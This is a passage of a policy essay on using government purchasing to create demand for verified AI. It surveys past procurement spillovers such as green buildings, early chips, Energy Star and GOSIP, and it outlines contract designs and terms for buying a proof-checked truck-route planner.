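The most careful evidence of spillover to private buyers comes from construction. Some Californian cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a label that a nonprofit awards to buildings that earn enough points for energy use, water use, materials and similar features. These rules did not apply to private developers. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers in those cities registered more buildings for LEED anyway.

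Cities that adopt such rules tend to be richer and greener, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading. Using data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius cars, which they used as a sign of green tastes. After matching, the two groups also no longer differed significantly in income, education or votes on environmental measures.

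For each year that a purchasing rule had been in force, adopting cities had 2.1 more private registrations than the matched cities. That is nearly 30 percent of the weighted average total of 7.4 registrations over the whole period. Neighbouring cities without a rule also gained 0.15 registrations a year, or about 12 percent. Their gain matters because a city with a green rule might also favour green developers when it issues building permits, but it couldn't do that in neighbouring cities.

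Results were weaker when Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, which controls for permanent differences between them. The effect in adopting cities was still positive but no longer statistically significant. It remained significant in the 80 neighbouring cities, which were compared with 291 matched cities. The loss of significance among adopters could mean that 26 cities were too few to detect the effect, or that the simpler comparison overestimated it.

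The study tested whether private developers followed because the rules made people aware of the label or because the rules lowered prices for green building services, and it found support for neither. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, where awareness should have mattered most, or in smaller markets, where extra orders should have cut prices most.

Simcoe and Toffel favour a third explanation, that the market was deadlocked. Architects and contractors didn't want to train for the label without customers, and developers didn't want to seek it without trained architects. The government's guaranteed orders encouraged the professionals to train first. Adopting cities gained about nine more accredited professionals a year, 22 percent more than average, though this estimate was only marginally significant.

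To test whether accredited professionals and private registrations influenced each other, Simcoe and Toffel used purchasing rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. Those rules should affect local developers only by increasing the number of professionals within reach. More professionals led to more private registrations, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. However, professionals in neighbouring cities were already seeking accreditation faster before the rules took effect, which fits this account less well. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate before adoption may explain it.

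In the model's terms, δ was probably negative. Registration and certification cost less than $3,000, and the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Certified buildings charged rents 3 to 5 percent higher, so developers could profit from the label once the professionals were available. Government is also a large customer, accounting for 26 percent of spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying the result where the government's share is small or buyers gain little directly, and both warnings apply to leading AI laboratories.

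The LEED results are counts of labels, not measurements of energy use. A developer can earn LEED points with bicycle racks, and some certified buildings may save no energy. An agency that made "verified AI" popular might likewise increase the number of systems sold with that label more than the number with safety proofs.

Government car fleets had a similar effect on fuel. According to Simcoe and Toffel, the economist Kenneth Corts found that government purchases of cars able to run on petrol or ethanol led local filling stations to offer more ethanol, which other drivers could then use.

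### Chips for missiles and the Moon

People who want governments to create markets often cite early integrated circuits. In the early 1960s, the Air Force chose the new chips for the guidance computer of its Minuteman II missile, and NASA's contractors chose them for the Apollo spacecraft, when almost nobody else would pay for them.

| Year | Value of production | Average price per chip | Defence share |
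|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Output of integrated circuits rose from about 80,000 to about 134 million in six years. Manufacturers learned to make fewer faulty chips, and lower prices attracted computer makers and then other industries. Private buyers spent almost nothing on chips in 1964 and nearly $200 million in 1968.

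The government didn't have to persuade a seller to change a product that private customers already liked. R was close to zero, so losing private revenue was hardly a concern. Defence buyers also wanted the same small, dependable circuits as commercial users, though earlier and more urgently. Chips might well have become cheap without the missiles, but later. Unlike the Californian study, this history has no comparison group, and firms such as Fairchild Semiconductor had developed much of the technology with their own money.

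Cheap chips spread to private buyers without the military's full assurance. Defence programmes required extra testing of individual parts and operation over a much wider range of temperatures. Manufacturers learned a lot about reliability from this work, which benefited their commercial products. But for decades they also sold separate military-grade parts at higher prices, and private buyers mostly chose the ordinary ones. By 1994 the Pentagon was telling its officials to rely more on commercial parts and standards.

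AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, since they already have tens of billions of dollars in private sales. A new company that sold only verified planners would be more like a chip maker in 1962. Even then, government orders would have to make verification cheaper, and the first buyers would have to pay much more than $1.

### Power-saving computers and airbags

In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that met the Environmental Protection Agency's new Energy Star criteria. A qualifying computer had to switch to a low-power state, typically 30 watts or less, when idle. Within a few years most new models on the general market had the feature.

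A separate federal model would have been inconvenient for manufacturers. Laptops had already made power-saving chips common, the feature added little to the price, and few customers objected to it. So both conditions for selling a single version held, with δ near zero and a higher D. Simcoe and Toffel cite earlier research suggesting that the government's preference led to more innovation in energy-efficient electronics. It's hard to separate the purchasing order's effect from that of the label, which EPA had introduced a year earlier and which manufacturers could use to advertise to any buyer.

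Many offices never saved the electricity. Surveys in the 1990s found machines whose power-saving feature was disabled or not working. A freight company that could switch off its checker would have even more reason to do so, because the checker sometimes rejects the cheapest route.

Airbags were harder to sell. General Motors offered them in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them over three model years. In the mid-1980s GSA ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with airbags for the driver. The order gave Ford a reason to fit airbags to an inexpensive mass-market car, and Ford soon offered them to private customers as an option.

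Ford sold several hundred thousand Tempos a year, so the order covered a small fraction of production. The option added hundreds of dollars to the price, and Ford kept selling the car without it, as the model would predict for a large δ. In 1984 the Transportation Department had ruled that manufacturers must phase in automatic protection for people in front seats, either airbags or self-fastening belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by the late 1990s.

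GSA's order probably helped by showing that an ordinary car could carry airbags and by putting thousands of such cars on the road. Regulators could point to that experience. But buyers who would not have paid for the option got airbags because the law required them.

### The network standard that agencies avoided

A purchasing mandate can also fail inside the government that issued it. In the 1980s, many governments expected computers to communicate through OSI (Open Systems Interconnection), a set of protocols that an international standards body was developing. The U.S. government made its own selection of these protocols, called GOSIP, a federal standard. According to *GOSIP Overview*, a 1991 guide, the standard took effect in February 1989 and became binding in August 1990 for new networking products and major upgrades.

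The government wanted the requirement to stimulate a commercial market, but it took effect before many of the products were available. According to History of Computer Communications, federal buyers faced a confusing choice of OSI protocols and a shortage of products that used them, and instead bought proven equipment for TCP/IP, the set of protocols the internet runs on.

Network administrators also found a loophole. The mandate covered what agencies bought, not what they used, so an agency could buy OSI software and keep running TCP/IP, according to a history paper that Bob Purvy quoted on a mailing list (karl (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, replies to him). The government generated some sales of OSI products this way, but products that went unused gave private companies no reason to adopt OSI.

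A federal panel reviewed the policy at the request of the White House budget office. The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs, and it recommended that agencies consider costs, existing equipment and the products on the market, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). The next year, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and allowed agencies to choose other open standards, including those for the internet.

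For private buyers δ was very large, because a network protocol is worth little if the people you want to reach don't use it. Sellers therefore offered OSI as an addition and kept TCP/IP. The government had also helped create TCP/IP, the eventual winner. The Pentagon's research agency paid for its development, and in 1983 the Pentagon switched its research network to it. Researchers and universities used the protocols every day, and their working products spread. Unlike the protocols GOSIP required, the Pentagon's already worked and had users who depended on them.

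A government that wrote its own format for AI safety proofs could repeat the mistake. Agencies might buy a proof, file it, and then install the version of the software they found to be faster.

### What economists find among contractors

Other economists have asked whether government contracts make companies innovate more. Their work is indirectly relevant to spillover, because a company that learns something on a public contract may sell it to private customers.

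Frank Lichtenberg (1988) estimated that an extra dollar of competitively awarded federal contracts led companies to spend about 54 cents more of their own money on research and development, in the hope of winning the next design competition. Viktor Slavtchev and Simon Wiederhold (2016) compared U.S. states and found that company-funded research increased when federal purchases shifted toward high-technology industries. They separated what the government buys from how much it spends, so bigger budgets alone don't explain the result.

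Research on green contracts gives mixed results. Bastian Krieger and Vera Zipperer (2022) found that German companies that won public contracts with environmental criteria became about 20 percentage points more likely to introduce greener products. Most of this effect came from small and medium-sized companies, and there was no clear effect on production processes. Among publicly traded U.S. contractors, winning green contracts appears to reduce emissions relative to company size, with no sign of lower sales to private customers. This is some evidence against Marron's crowding out, at least for products that large companies can make in greater numbers.

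Sofia Lundberg and colleagues (2015) found that environmental requirements in Swedish public contracts for cleaning services had at most a weak influence on the behaviour of potential suppliers. If only companies that already comply bid, the government gets a greener cleaner but the market doesn't change. An AI tender that requires something every serious vendor already does, such as publishing test results, would probably leave the market unchanged too.

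None of this research shows that private customers switched to the product the government had demanded. Research spending doesn't measure what customers buy, and a company may sell its greener product only to public buyers. Simcoe and Toffel's study is more useful here because it counts decisions by private developers.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by what the requirement did to private buyers, which is the model's δ.

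| Case | Effect on private buyers | Sellers' choice | What private buyers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green buildings | Higher rents, once trained professionals were available | Professionals served both markets | More labelled buildings |
| Early chips | Few private buyers at first | Same technology, later with separate military grades | Cheap chips without the extra military testing |
| Energy Star computers | Almost none | One version | The feature, often switched off |
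| Airbags | Hundreds of dollars on the price | Two versions | An option, until the law required it |
| OSI protocols | Incompatible with the networks they used | Two versions | TCP/IP |

The C2 security rating for operating systems belongs beside Energy Star, since vendors had little reason to maintain a less secure edition for offices.

The sorting fits the outcomes but doesn't test the model. Nobody measured δ or D beforehand, and anyone who already knows that private drivers avoided airbags will assign that case a large δ. The cases are also a poor sample, because people write histories of the chip industry and not of the many purchases that changed nothing. GOSIP may be well documented only because the internet became so important.

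Two patterns seem more certain. Private buyers got the government's product when it cost them little or benefited them directly, but they got little of what the government wanted when it made the product worse for them, unless a law followed. A large government share of the market helped when the industry was new or suppliers were waiting for customers.

Verified AI falls on both sides of that line, depending on what the government orders. A proven firewall or a proven version of a widely used software library runs almost as fast as an unproven one, and maintaining a separate unproven version would double the work of every later change, so private customers would probably receive the same code. A proof-checked truck planner could spread among freight companies that pay for their own accidents. A mildly optimizing planner, which in the earlier example produced plans 22 percent more expensive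 than an unrestricted one, would almost certainly remain a government-only version.

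## How could a purchase of verified AI be designed?

An agency that wants a safety guarantee can reject bids that lack one or score them lower. It can also ask every bidder for a written argument that its system is safe, fund the development itself, or promise to buy any product that meets a standard. The designs differ mainly in who loses money if proving safety is harder than expected.

### A condition of eligibility

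On 11 May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. The group asked him to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed a government evaluation before release and received a "greenlight". The rule would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would help develop the tests, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

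The condition requested in the letter is testing rather than proof, with no set pass mark, so its strength would depend on what the testers counted as a pass. A routing company with $20 million in revenue would fall below both thresholds, even if it built its planner on a covered developer's model.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) argues for voluntary testing. The think tank doubted that a president had legal authority to force developers to undergo a review. Developers could instead offer their models to CAISI for testing, and the government's cybersecurity agency could help others prepare for what the tests found. Developers would gain protection from a public backlash and perhaps avoid stricter rules. The legal doubt is weaker for a contract condition, because a developer that dislikes the condition can decline to bid.

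Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release. Mondaq reports that it expressly creates no licensing requirement. TechTarget points out that nobody yet knew whether testing would stay voluntary in practice for companies bidding on government contracts. If officials quietly favoured companies that volunteered, testing would become much like a formal condition of bidding, but without published thresholds.

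A greenlight also gives the government leverage over any company it is quarrelling with, as it was with Anthropic. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that reviewers step aside if their part of the government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. That would help only if the reviewers' superiors stepped aside too.

The relief agency could set the same kind of condition for its checker, but require a proof instead of the tests. It should do this only after finding at least two sellers that can supply such a proof.

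### Extra credit for stronger evidence

If the agency isn't sure that anyone will offer a proof, it can reward a proof instead of requiring one. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recommends positive incentives for "verified-safe systems", including priority in federal purchasing for companies that lead on safety. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also lists procurement among the ways to align demand for AI safety with commercial incentives.

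Suppose two companies bid for the truck planner. Company A offers complete test records, and company B offers a checker with a machine-checked proof. The agency allots 70 points to price, using the formula from the earlier draft criterion, and 15 each to ease of use and assurance.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | $500,000 | $620,000 |
| Price points | 70 | 56.5 |
| Ease of use | 12 | 11 |
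| Assurance | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 87 | 82.5 |

Company A wins, but if the agency had given no points for test records, A would have scored 82 and B would have won by half a point. Giving partial credit for weaker evidence reduces the premium that the agency can pay for a proof.

A stated price preference is easier to predict. The agency announces that it will add, say, 25 percent to the price of any bid without a proof when it compares bids. Company A's $500,000 bid then counts as $625,000, so Company B wins and is paid the $620,000 it bid. U.S. law already gives some small businesses in poor areas a similar advantage of up to 10 percent over large competitors.

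The agency can derive the preference rate from its own estimates. In the earlier example, verification was worth up to $330,000 a year, or 66 percent of A's price. A 25 percent preference is more cautious because it pays off even if the checker lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by only about one percentage point, half the assumed reduction.

Arbel acknowledges that companies may collect safety rewards for ordinary improvements, because scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable. He argues that audits can catch some of this, and that modest research subsidies wouldn't tempt laboratories that already have strong reasons to invest in capability. The temptation is greater in a tender, where a few points can decide the whole contract. A proof is harder to obtain through ordinary improvements, because somebody still has to write it, however capable the planner becomes.

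### A safety case from every bidder

A proof about the checker covers only part of what can go wrong. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a 2024 project for an AI governance course, Madalina Nicolai proposes using safety cases in procurement and argues that governments could do so without changing their purchasing frameworks.

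For the truck planner, the top claim might be that the planner will cause no more serious accidents than the dispatchers do. The bidder would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

- The checker never releases a plan that breaks the bridge and shelter rules (a machine-checked proof).
- The map's load limits are correct (dated inspection records).
- Drivers receive only released plans (a report from an outside security tester).
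- Dangers outside the rules, such as tired drivers, are no worse than before (accident records and a trial).

The format makes missing evidence visible, because a bidder with an excellent proof but no inspection records would have an empty space under the second claim.

The main objection to safety cases is that the seller writes the argument and already knows the conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer had finished the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft that had flown safely for years must be safe.

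An agency can reduce this risk by paying an independent engineer to challenge the bidder's safety case. It could give the engineer two weeks and a fixed fee to find the weakest claim, then require the bidder to answer in writing. Safety cases are still hard to compare, because two bidders may divide the problem differently. They work better as a condition for putting a system into operation than as a scored part of the bid.

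The buyer also needs to specify when risk assessments are due. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* reports that agency staff and vendors were often unsure when to do them during a federal purchase. The relief agency could ask for a two-page outline with the bid, the full case before the first truck leaves, and an update after each major change.

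### Paying for development first

The cost of a proof is less likely to deter bidders if the agency pays for the research first, as DARPA did for its verified helicopter software.

In Europe, *pre-commercial procurement* lets a public buyer pay several companies to develop competing solutions in stages, dropping the weakest after each stage. The relief agency might pay five companies $30,000 each for a design, three of them $150,000 each for a checker with a proof, and two of them $100,000 each for a field trial. The total would be $800,000, about the cost of one checker at seL4's higher rate plus some testing. The agency would then hold a separate tender for the finished product.

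Britain has started something similar for AI. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* opened on 31 August 2026 with four challenges, including one on testing the security and resilience of AI agents. It pays, partly upfront, for technology that is past early research but unproven in use, and companies keep their intellectual property. So a relief agency using this model would need to secure a permanent right to recheck and rebuild the checker. Otherwise it could find itself unable to inspect what it bought, like the British officials who couldn't inspect their Chinooks' software.

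Development money can produce a good demonstration that nobody buys, as happened with DARPA's helicopter project. The agency could address this by adding an option to buy at a fixed price, where the law allows, so that the winner of the field trial has a customer.

### A promise to buy vaccines

An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price once it meets a published standard. If no product meets the standard, the buyer pays nothing. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

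*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains the problem that these commitments address. A vaccine company has to build a factory before it negotiates a price, and a powerful buyer can then push the price down towards the cost of each dose. Companies expect this and build too little capacity, or never develop the vaccine. A seller of software proofs has the same worry, because it has already paid its engineers by the time a government asks for a discount.

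Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a vaccine purchasing scheme run by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. According to Gavi's *How it works*, each manufacturer had to commit to supplying part of an annual target of 200 million doses for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a proportional share of the $1.5 billion. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, was entitled to $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses. An independent committee decided which vaccines met the standard.

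In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, at more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the scheme, cite an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. They concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the purchase commitment, but they compare the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine.

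The commitment did much less for research. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found that it had "very little influence" on development, because two suitable vaccines were already in advanced trials when the donors chose the disease. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by Doctors Without Borders, calls the choice of disease a basic flaw. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price.

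The final evaluation, published by Gavi after the pilot ended in 2020, again found no evidence that vaccines in the pipeline had been developed faster. Supply had grown, despite serious early shortages. Demand forecasts had been consistently too high, which reduced manufacturers' confidence. Price competition was weak because a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, entered late. Its entry lowered the price to $2 in June 2020, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020).

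Critics thought the $3.50 price was too generous. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but they argue that setting the price too low does far more harm than setting it too high. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent risk that the manufacturers would refuse the lower price.

### What a commitment for AI would have to specify

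Britain already uses an advance purchase commitment for AI hardware. In June 2026, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced a £150 million commitment to buy new chips that outperform the best existing ones. The scheme rewards speed, which is easy to measure, but not safety.

The vaccine results suggest that a commitment works best for a product that is nearly finished, such as the truck checker. A general-purpose model with a proof that it never causes harm is a distant target. Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might bring larger benefits, and a promise to buy such a model would cost nothing unless somebody built it. But companies wouldn't invest in building it without an agreed definition of harm for a committee to apply.

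For the checker, the commitment would have to settle the following:

- **Standard.** The formal rules, the assumptions a proof may make, the accepted proof tools and a minimum level of performance.
- **Judge.** A committee, independent of buyers and sellers, that reruns the proof and says yes or no.
- **Unit of payment.** A year of actual use by one agency. A payment per copy would make no sense for software that costs nothing to copy.
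- **Upkeep.** How long the seller must keep the proof current, and at what maximum price.
- **Closing date.** When the offer ends, and who may change the standard before then.

Suppose ten agencies each agree to pay up to $60,000 a year for five years, and a fund adds $60,000 for each of the first 15 agency-years. If all ten start together, the seller collects the fund's full $900,000 within 18 months. That would cover the proof even at the higher estimate of $720,000, and the agencies' own payments would cover upkeep.

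The agencies' own payments would also show whether they want the product. In the vaccine scheme, recipient countries paid part of the cost. Kremer and colleagues describe such payments as a market test, which stops a fund from buying products that meet the standard but that nobody wants. If a government had required its agencies to pay for the OSI network protocols only when they used them, it would have learned early that few agencies were using them.

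### Pooled demand

Allied governments could share a proof, as the ten agencies do in this example. The vaccine scheme worked this way, with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buying for dozens of countries.

Shared buying seems to require shared rules, and one agency may want three days of water at each shelter where another is satisfied with one. The seller can avoid the conflict by proving a more general statement:

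For any map and reserve level, any plan the checker accepts overloads no bridge on that map and keeps every shelter above that reserve level.

Each agency then enters its own map and reserve level, and the proof covers them all. But a mistake in the shared definitions would affect every agency, so each should test the checker on its own set of bad plans before relying on it.

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for Britain's Social Market Foundation, proposes a wider programme to create demand for AI assurance technology. It recommends £50 million for prizes, advance commitments and similar rewards, with private donors matching the money, and £10 million in early grants. One suggested prize of £10 million would reward techniques that let a developer prove facts about a model without revealing private data. The briefing also recommends safety standards in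 public purchasing and an agreement with the United States and the EU to align standards.

They don't propose joint purchases, but common standards would make such purchases easier. They think companies hesitate because future rules are unclear and demand is weak. Their forecast of a $276 billion market by 2030 is less useful, and a government shouldn't size a fund on it, because it comes from an investment firm's projection that started from $1.6 billion in 2023. The optimistic vaccine forecasts are a reason to offer firm orders instead.

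### Choosing a design

| Design | Who has proposed or used it | If nobody finishes a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of eligibility | Americans for Responsible Innovation, for testing | The agency gets no valid bids |
| Extra points or price preference | Arbel, for safety incentives in general | The agency buys an ordinary planner |
| Safety case | Nicolai | The agency has to judge a weaker argument |
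| Paid development | UK government; European public buyers | The agency loses what it has spent |
| Advance commitment | Kremer and colleagues, for vaccines; Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, for AI assurance | Sellers lose what they have invested |

A single agency buying the truck checker would probably do best to pay for development first, then issue a tender that requires the proof. This limits the cost, and the agency learns whether a proof is feasible before it excludes any bidders. An advance commitment makes more sense once several agencies have agreed on the rules.

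### Terms for the truck planner

Under any of these designs, the guarantee will last only as long as the contract requires the supplier to keep it current. The main terms could read as follows.

Under one possible contract for an AI that plans truck routes, the guarantee covers every plan that a checker program releases for the truck types listed in the annex. The checker must reject any route over a bridge that no engineer has inspected since its last flood. For each version of the checker, the contractor delivers the source code, the formal rules, the proof and a complete list of its assumptions. The certificate begins when the agency has rerun the proof and built the program itself, and it ends when the checker or the rules change. The contractor must give 30 days' notice before changing the checker, or 24 hours' notice for an urgent security repair, but it may change the planner at any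 time if it tells the agency the same day. No changed checker may release plans until it has a new certificate. The contractor pays for the new proof if it asked for the change, and the agency pays if it changed the rules. If a certificate ends, the last certified checker that matches the current rules stays in use. If none exists, two dispatchers must check every bridge crossing and shelter delivery by hand before drivers receive a plan. Over any month, released plans may cost at most 3 percent more than those of a reference planner that the agency stored at the time of award, run on the same data without a checker. If they exceed that limit for two months in a row, the agency may end the contract.

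Term 6 uses a reference planner because, if the agency compared the seller's current planner with and without the checker, the seller could make the checker's performance loss look small by making the planner worse. The 3 percent limit matches the point at which the checker stopped being worth its price in the earlier example.

The fallback in term 5 keeps the planner running because having dispatchers write the plans again would raise the agency's transport costs by nearly $8,700 a day, or about $790,000 over three months. Two extra dispatchers at $400 a day each would cost about $73,000 over the same period.

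An agency that wanted mild optimization could keep most of these terms. A daily log would replace the certificate, showing that the seller's AI had chosen from ten plans drawn by the agency's own program. The agency, not the seller, would have to control the number of plans drawn. Term 6 would have to allow a much larger loss, about 25 percent with the cost figures used earlier.

### Proofs made easy

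A seller that has to produce a proof has an incentive to prove something easier. It might assume that every truck weighs less than 10 tonnes, or that no two trucks share a bridge. A proof can even rest on assumptions that contradict each other, and such assumptions imply every claim, true or false.

The agency's best defence is to write the formal rules before it sees any bids. It can also measure how much a bidder's guarantee covers by replaying last year's trips and counting those that satisfy all of the bidder's assumptions. If a bidder assumes trucks under 10 tonnes, and 6,000 of 10,000 trips fit that assumption, the guarantee would have covered 60 percent of trips and the agency could award 60 percent of the assurance points. Contradictory assumptions would score zero, because no trip could satisfy them.

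Sellers may also try to influence the rules. Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is close to market, companies may lobby for specifications that fit their own approach and shut out rivals. They suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money. If a single agency writes the rules, it could at least publish every comment it receives on the draft, with the sender's name.

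### Waivers under deadline

Buyers undermine guarantees too, as defence officials did when they waived the Orange Book's requirements. Suppose the flood season starts in three weeks and the planner is ready, but the proof is three months late. In the earlier example, running the planner without the checker raised the yearly chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. Doing so for three months would add half a point, or $100,000 in expected losses. If the only alternative were to spend $790,000 on dispatchers, an official would waive the requirement, and those figures would justify the decision.

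The greater harm from a waiver comes later, because a seller that expects one has little reason to finish this proof or start the next, and its competitors will come to expect waivers too. A rule against waivers is unlikely to hold in an emergency, so the contract should make lateness expensive for the seller. The agency could hold back $200,000 of the first year's $620,000 until it accepts the proof, and reduce that sum by $10,000 for each week of delay. After three months, the seller would have permanently lost $130,000. The Air Force used a similar holdback when it accepted tankers with a faulty camera system.

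The agency should also make each waiver expire after 30 days unless a named senior official signs it again and publishes the reason. Monthly renewal is inconvenient, and after several renewals someone will probably ask why the proof is still missing.
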